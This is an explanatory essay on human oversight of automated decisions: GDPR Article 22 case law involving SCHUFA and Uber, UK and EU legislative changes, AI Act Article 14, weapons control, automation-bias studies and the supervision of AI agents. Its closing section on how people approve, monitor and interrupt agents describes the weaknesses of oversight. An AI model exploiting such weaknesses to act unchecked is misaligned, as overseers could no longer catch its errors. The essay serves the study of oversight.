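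The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

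The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR causes most of the difficulty. Read literally, it would let a company avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Regulators and courts therefore have to judge whether the person really took part in the decision.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in British public bodies, distinguishes human review during a decision from review afterwards. Review during the decision helps determine whether Article 22 applies. Review afterwards can be a duty once the law applies, for example when someone who has lost a benefit asks for a human to look at the case. Even a careful later review doesn't change the fact that software alone stopped the payments.

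### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has issued guidelines on human review. SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* (2019) quotes the Board's requirement that a person who intervenes have "the appropriate authority and capability to change" the decision. Under the guidelines, reviewers should also consider all the relevant data. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), adopted similar criteria in 2019. It said reviewers should not routinely apply the software's recommendation and must weigh it up and interpret it.

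A reviewer can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others. A clerk may see an applicant's whole file but have no authority to depart from the software's recommendation. A director may have that authority but see only a credit score. Even a reviewer who has the full file and the authority to overrule the software may still approve everything without reading it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* gives the example of a factory that monitors a worker's productivity and automatically sets the pay for each shift. That decision is solely automated, and would still be if a supervisor only passed the figure to the payroll department. It would probably no longer be solely automated if the supervisor checked whether a machine had broken down during the shift and could raise the pay if it had.

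Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, under the ICO's March 2026 draft, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO also considers that designing or building a system does not by itself count as meaningful involvement, because that work comes before any real decision.

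Copyright law, by contrast, can count design work done in advance. In *Nova*, the British case about a pool game, Jones could be the author of every screen because he had designed the images and written the rules. The difference makes sense because Article 22 protects the person affected by the decision, and an engineer who last year wrote a rule for blocking drivers has not considered why this particular driver's ratings fell. The EU's AI Act covers design separately, by requiring developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

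### When a credit score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It estimates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

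The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Since lenders drew strongly on the score, the score itself significantly affected the applicant. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law provided one.

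The Court was worried about a gap in protection. People subject to solely automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. This is a persuasive reason for the ruling, since OQ had faced this problem.

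The reasoning about what counts as a decision is less secure. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it was less clear that a score is a decision, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court did not define "draws strongly" or say how often a lender has to follow the score. A lender that refuses 99% of people with low scores probably draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70% might not.

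The ruling makes it harder for a scoring company to defend itself by pointing to the bank employee who signed the refusal. The employee's signature no longer protects the company if the score effectively determines the result.

### Uber's team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined a claim of human review on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts, telling them they had broken their contracts by committing fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app and asked Uber for information about the decisions.

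Uber replied that its decisions were not solely automated. When its software signalled possible fraud, it said, one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the court found that Uber had not shown that this was much more than a symbolic act. Three facts stood out:

- Nobody from Uber had contacted the drivers personally.
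- The drivers had no chance to give their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

The first two facts are strong evidence in a fraud case, because a driver may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the data. They would count for less if the reviewer only had to check whether a driving licence had expired. The missing examples hurt Uber because Uber was the party that knew what the Kraków team did. The ruling doesn't establish that the team did nothing. Uber lost the point because it offered too little proof of what a person had contributed, much as the man in Prague did with the business contract picture.

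BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court upheld the information requests of three of the four drivers. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified a complete refusal. The drivers won the right to information, not the return of their accounts, and enforcing that right took further litigation. In October 2023 a lower court held that Uber had failed to comply and owed €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). That amount corresponds to 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day.

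The appeal court also ruled that day in a case brought by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides, among other things. One question was whether such decisions affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, so the case is more useful on the third condition than on what a reviewer must do. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, writes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms in the Uber and Ola cases.

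### An €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022.

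Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

This case was easier than the one about the Kraków team because the authority found no human involvement to evaluate. Both findings can also be true for fraud, since software may have blocked the driver at once and an employee may have looked at the case afterwards. Even an excellent investigation would then come too late for the first decision, because the driver had already stopped earning. A company could cite the need to block suspected fraudsters quickly as a reason to use one of the exceptions, but that need doesn't make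 the block a human decision.

The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. No court had made a final ruling when the Board posted the notice in October.

In the Dutch class action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation bringing the case claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when it automatically sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. Adding a reviewer would do little to solve this, because passengers won't wait while someone considers which car to send. If the foundation is right that these decisions are significant, the outcome will probably depend on Article 22's exceptions.

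### Britain replaces the ban

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if it lacked "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, finances or other characteristics.

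The Act doesn't define "meaningful". If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can make regulations that specify whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement. This could give companies certainty, but it would also let a government declare a weak form of review sufficient.

The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who could reject recommendations but never reads them would pass this test, but should fail the one for ordinary organisations.

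Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions. The main remaining restriction covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on software alone if it informs people and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result.

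A British lender therefore has less to gain than a German lender from using a token reviewer, because it can admit that its software makes the decision and offer the safeguards. But applicants may have to ask before any human looks at their case, and those who don't understand why they were refused may never ask. Whether the British rule protects people better probably depends on how many use these rights and how often their challenges succeed.

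ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the regulator's work on recruitment, describes solely automated decisions as ones that don't reflect "real human control over the end result". The regulator says the new wording has not changed its view, since it had long refused to count a "rubber stamp" as meaningful involvement. However, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice.

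The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) indicates that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change by March 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the GDPR amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament in July. No adopted amendment to Article 22 had appeared by early December, so the EU and Britain now attach different consequences to much the same question of whether human involvement was meaningful.

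### Three hundred cases a day

Suppose that a lender's software recommends refusing 300 loan applications a day. An employee reviews each one before the refusal goes out, and overturns two. These numbers are invented, but they are the kind of figures a regulator might receive:

overturn rate = 2 ÷ 300 = 0.67%

time per case = 480 minutes ÷ 300 = 1.6 minutes, or 96 seconds

The second figure assumes an eight-hour day without breaks. Whether the review is a rubber stamp depends partly on how many of the recommendations were wrong, so the first figure alone is not enough to conclude that it is.

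| Wrong recommendations | Most errors she can have caught | Fewest wrong refusals sent out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 300 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 300 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 30 of 300 | 2 of 30 | 28 |

The overturn rate is 0.67% in every row, but in the first row the reviewer may be excellent and her software accurate, while in the last she misses at least 28 errors a day. She may have done worse than the table suggests, because the two recommendations she overturned could have been correct.

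Article 22 doesn't require a reviewer to be right, so the error rate is only evidence about whether she takes part in the decisions. A careful person can miss a well-hidden mistake. But if the 28 errors included applicants whose salary the software had plainly misread, it would be hard to believe she was reading the files.

The regulator would also need to know how she works:

| Further fact | Suggests meaningful review | Suggests token review |
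|---|---|---|
| Time per case | She spends longer on the difficult files | She approves refusals in batches |
| Data seen | The application, the supporting documents and the reasons for the score | Only the score and the recommendation |
| Authority | She can approve the loan herself | A manager usually reverses her |
| Sanctions for overturning | None, if she gives a sensible reason | Each overturn lowers her bonus |
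| Training | She knows which kinds of applicant the software misjudges | She knows only how to use the screen |
| Timing | The refusal waits for her | The applicant has already received it |

The time the employee spends on each case may vary widely around the 96-second average. If 280 applicants are under the legal age for a loan, she could check their dates of birth in about 39 seconds each and still have 15 minutes for each of the other 20. If all 300 cases depend on irregular income and disputed debts, 96 seconds is probably too short for any of them. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so her review could be meaningful for some applicants but only token for others.

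The lender could estimate how many errors she misses by having a second person review a random sample of the 298 refusals she upheld, without seeing the score or her answer. Suppose the second reviewer checks 100 and finds no errors. If eight of the 298 were wrong, there would be less than a 4% chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of them, so probably fewer than eight are wrong. This is much better evidence than the overturn rate, though it depends on the second reviewer's judgement.

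A higher overturn rate wouldn't prove much either. An employee who overturned 60 cases at random would have a rate of 20% without considering any of the applications. If regulators set a minimum rate, lenders could tell employees to meet it, and the overturns would be like the token edits a company might make to claim a copyright.

The *SCHUFA* ruling complicates this, because the Court of Justice relied on how often banks followed the score. In the example, the lender refuses 298 of the 300 applicants the software recommends refusing, which surely counts as "almost all cases". A scoring company could object that the employee agrees so often because the score is accurate and she reaches the same conclusion from the file.

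The lender could test that objection by giving her similar files with the score hidden. If she still refuses nearly everyone, she seems to be basing her decisions on the files. If she approves many more loans, the score accounted for many of her refusals. The Court did not ask for evidence like this, and it is unclear whether such evidence would help the scoring company. It would help the lender show that its employee had made the decision, which Uber failed to show about its team in Kraków.

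## Human oversight as a design duty, and evidence on whether it works

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a regulator considers whether the lender's employee took part in each refusal. The EU's AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the software she uses. If she sees only a score and a button marked "approve", she has little control over the decision, however conscientious she is.

### What an overseer must be able to do

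The duty covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing credit, screening job applicants and ranking emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

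| What Article 14 requires | What it could mean for the lender's employee |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that it misjudges people with irregular incomes |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She knows that reviewers tend to accept its recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 40 is a percentage or a rank |
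| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve the loan herself |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt it if it starts refusing everyone in one town |

A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation using the system, here the lender. Article 14 specifies how many overseers are needed only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but this rule does not apply in policing and border control where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

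Article 14 concerns what the overseer could do, so a provider could comply fully even if the lender's employee approved every refusal unread. The lender might then be breaking the GDPR, as well as a separate duty in the AI Act to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But even a careful employee can't make up for software that she has no means of stopping. For Article 14, an investigator would look at the interface, the instructions and any user tests, and for Article 22 of the GDPR, at a log of her work on real applications.

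These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because it only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the problem. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that responsibility for this bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. This matters because the provider writes the warning, but the lender decides whether the employee has 96 seconds for each case and whether she loses a bonus for overturning a refusal.

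Some oversight requirements are also easier to check than others. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists by pressing it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that overseers are also supposed to interpret outputs correctly and decide when not to use them. The only convincing way to check those abilities is to give overseers a mix of good and bad outputs and count the bad ones they catch.

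### Tracking and tracing

Article 14 lists abilities without defining control. Campaigners and diplomats had already spent years discussing "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition for any autonomous system. They began by rejecting the idea that having a person present is enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on helps cause the result without controlling it. In their view, meaningful control has two necessary conditions:

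- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The tracking condition depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that gave good results in telling wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

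The tracing condition comes from a familiar idea about blame. A drunk driver who cannot control the car when it crashes is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people and a machine, so responsibility can be traced from a pilot back to the engineers who designed the cockpit.

Suppose a hospital's software ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a nurse named Marta can change the order. Most of the seriously ill patients in the software's training records had come by ambulance, so it gives great weight to how a patient arrived. It puts a man having a heart attack near the bottom of the list because his wife drove him in.

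A tester could check tracking by changing one fact at a time in the man's record. Changing his chest pain to a sprained wrist should move him down the list, while changing his arrival by car to arrival by ambulance should make little difference. If the second change moves him more than the first, the software is tracking the wrong thing, like the classifier that relied on snow.

Tracing also fails if no one person understands both the problem with the software and their own responsibility for the order. The engineers may know about the problem but assume that nurses will correct for it, while Marta knows she is responsible for the order but believes the software goes by symptoms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do.

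Changing the facts shows how the conditions come apart:

| Version of the triage system | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Fails for seriously ill people who arrive by car | Fails |
| The engineers tell Marta about the problem, and she has time to look at each patient | Probably met, if she moves the right people up | Met |
| The engineers fix the software but think its effects are the hospital's business, and the hospital doesn't understand its limits | Probably met | Fails |
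| A manager knowingly has the software favour patients with private insurance | Arguably met, because it follows the manager's reasons | Met |

In the second version, Marta makes up for faulty software, which the definition allows because it treats operators as part of the system. The last version is uncomfortable, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. They also leave open whose reasons are relevant. A critic could fairly call this the hardest part of the problem, since patients and the manager would give different answers. The definition is more useful for finding out why control failed than for deciding what a hospital should prioritize.

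### Control or judgment over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. Governments have discussed them mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many governments, along with campaign groups, wanted rules requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. The United States preferred the wording of its own Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

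A missile that finds its own target after launch could meet a standard of human "judgment" but not one of human "control". The officer who launched it may have judged carefully whether to use it in that area at that time, but can't steer it afterwards. The American wording, "judgment", plainly allows this. Supporters of "control" consider "judgment" too passive, because it could cover someone who approves an attack and then has no way to prevent a mistake.

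The difference is smaller under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition. They think a future weapon could remain under control without a person deciding on each attack shortly before it happens, if people understand the weapon and use it only in suitable conditions. The word "appropriate" is a bigger difficulty with the American phrase, because it leaves each government to decide how much judgment is enough.

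The negotiators eventually used both "judgement" and "control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts on these weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also proposed practical measures that would constrain a commander more than either word. These included limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, as well as making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time.

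The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records governments' comments on it at a preparatory meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said states should choose their own forms and methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Turkey's point about constant control is reasonable, but if every state also chooses its own methods, the agreed words may not restrict anyone.

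The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for firmer limits in August. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft report as a basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude its example of a bus that briefly carries soldiers and has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

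The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could also make tracing difficult. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that the definition covers weapons and other components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to determine in advance what makes up the weapon. If so, it would also be hard to name a person in advance who understands it.

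AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to work towards international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

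### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

An oversight rule is useful only if the overseer can notice when the system is wrong. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

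| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, and even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. However, the drops are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions rather than with none, so part of each drop is the loss of the help that correct suggestions gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, a figure that probably refers to odds, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below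 the level without AI.

Doctors also have trouble with mistakes in fluent text. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors did significantly worse. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, which is probably more training than most overseers will get. The result casts doubt on whether a duty to keep people aware of automation bias is effective, because these physicians had every reason to be aware of it.

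Further training in the subject itself may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, found that the more advanced group had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. The size of that effect is very uncertain with so few participants, but its direction agrees with the mammogram study.

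Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

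Results from an experiment may not carry over to a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a serious error, because the researchers didn't plant any.

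### Teams of people and machines

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The Living Library reproduces their abstract, which covers studies published from January 2020 to June 2023. They compared each team with whichever partner did better alone:

effect size = (team's average score − better partner's average score) ÷ standard deviation

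Martech Zone reports an overall result of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat only about 41% of the better partner's results, where 50% would mean no difference. This means that combining a person with an AI system often produces worse results than the stronger partner could achieve alone. It doesn't mean that AI makes people worse, since teams generally beat people working without AI.

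According to MIT Sloan, combining humans and AI was more promising on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content. Overseers mostly make decisions rather than create content, and because AI has improved greatly since 2023, they now more often oversee systems that outperform them. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. The suggested explanations are that experts override advice they distrust and that their own skills may decline as they rely on AI.

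*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds that experiments often leave people little opportunity to learn how to work with the AI. This is a good objection to treating the −0.23 as permanent. Marta could improve if someone told her each week which patients the software had misjudged. The lender's employee would find it harder to learn, because nobody finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid the loan.

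Evidence from a workflow with planned checkpoints is more encouraging. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested HLER, a system that restricts what language models can do in a social science project and stops at certain points so a person can review the work. Compared with unconstrained models, HLER sharply reduced critical failures, such as analyses the data could not support. The benefit was largest on a historical dataset that few publications had used and that was unfamiliar to the models. Many projects still failed to support their causal claims. The comparison also tested the restrictions and the human review together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the review.

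A simple calculation shows why the same reviewer can help one system and harm another. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong outputs and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones:

final accuracy = (system's accuracy × 0.95) + (system's error rate × 0.5)

| System's accuracy alone | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 94.6% |

With the 99% system, she corrects 5 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduces about 50. To correct as many errors as she introduces, she would have to be 99 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one.

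This calculation treats all errors alike, which is a mistake in an emergency department. If Marta wrongly moves someone up the list, other patients may wait ten minutes longer, but if she correctly moves up the man with the heart attack, she may save his life. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to raise average accuracy. A hospital testing its overseers should therefore measure both the harm they prevent and the harm they cause, and might ask them to concentrate on the patients the software is most likely to rank wrongly.

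### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight therefore makes matters worse by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a biased or unreliable system by pointing to the official who reviews its output, instead of fixing the system or justifying its use in the first place.

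Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm would first have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 applies alongside duties on risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met those duties. It is not supposed to make a bad system acceptable. Removing the reviewer would also leave the system in place, with one fewer chance for someone to notice that it had misjudged a person.

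This reply is persuasive about the Act as written, but less so about how companies may use it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" without specifying how a provider must prove it, so a provider might rely on a manual and a stop button. Green's demand for evidence would fill that gap and is compatible with the Act. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, claims more broadly that there is "no evidence that it actually works". The HLER results and the better performance of experienced radiologists count against that claim. The evidence better supports Green's narrower point that nobody should assume a particular kind of oversight works before testing it.

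### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adapted the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to describe an operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Elish argues that blaming the pilots draws attention away from how automation had shaped their skills and situation.

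A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault and so was not purely a scapegoat, but the criminal penalty fell entirely on the person with the least influence over the car's design.

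The best reply to Elish is that someone who expects to answer for a system has a reason to watch it carefully, and that the unfairness comes from giving people responsibility without the means to exercise it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly want tracing to ensure that someone can prevent harm, not just to find someone to blame afterwards. Under their definition, an operator who couldn't have known about a system's limits doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, and responsibility may lie with the system's designers.

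Article 14 could help or hurt an operator in this position. If the man with the heart attack dies in the waiting room, Marta could use the article's list to show that the provider never told her about the ambulance problem. But the provider might point to a warning on page 90 of the manual and argue that she could have overridden the ranking. A trial with other nurses would be useful evidence. If most of them also left the man near the bottom of the ranking, given the same manual and the same amount of time, it would be unfair to treat his death as Marta's personal failure.

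## Who answers for what an AI agent does

Marta can look at the software's ranking before anyone treats a patient. But an AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction, and the person who gives it a job may see only the result. Suppose Dana, who owns a bakery in Ohio, tells an agent in one sentence to reorder flour. In 60 actions, the agent checks her stock records, compares suppliers, writes to two of them, fills in an order form, accepts the seller's terms and pays.

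Small error rates add up over a job of 60 actions. If each action has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Most mistakes might be harmless, such as a misspelled file name, but one could be an order for 6,000 bags of flour instead of 60, and the seller would expect someone to pay.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

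| What Dana does | What she decides | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Whether that action goes ahead | A bad request among dozens of routine ones |
| Approves a plan | Whether the proposed steps make sense | A sensible step that the agent carries out badly |
| Sets permissions in advance | Which actions, websites and sums to allow | A harmful action that her rules permit |
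| Monitors the agent and can interrupt it | Whether to stop it while it works | Anything that happens before she notices |

Approving each action gives Dana the most chances to catch the mistake, but she may have to answer up to 60 requests, and automation bias makes her likely to read the later ones less carefully. Approving a plan takes much less time, but even if the plan is what she wants, such as "order 60 bags from the cheapest supplier", the agent could still type the wrong number into the form.

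Permissions work even when nobody is watching. A $2,000 spending limit would allow an order of 60 bags at $25 each ($1,500) but block the mistaken order of 6,000 ($150,000). But Dana has to think of the danger beforehand, and the limit would not stop the agent from buying 60 bags of the wrong flour. Monitoring can catch problems she didn't think of if they develop slowly enough for her to react, so it is of little use against a payment that takes one second.

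### What users approve and when they interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks users to approve each action by default but can run without asking if they allow it.

| Measure | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
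| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, after about 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

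Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, probably because they have changed how they supervise. Once they turn off approval requests, they can no longer refuse a bad action when the agent asks, so they have to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run to the end. The figures also don't show why people interrupted, and some may only have wanted to add a detail they had forgotten.

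Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, and adds that some users may be adjusting the default setting to suit themselves. The most experienced users may also have been more comfortable with automation from their first week, in which case the increase partly reflects which users stayed. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged nearly five a day.

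The study is also limited because Anthropic could follow whole workflows in only one product, Claude Code. For agents that other companies build on its models, it could examine only isolated actions and could not tell how they combined. Such an analysis could easily miss Dana's problem, because filling in an order form looks harmless until someone compares the quantity with her instruction.

Other figures suggest that people seldom refuse agents' permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives a 93% approval rate. As with the lender's employee who overturned two refusals a day, this rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were careless.

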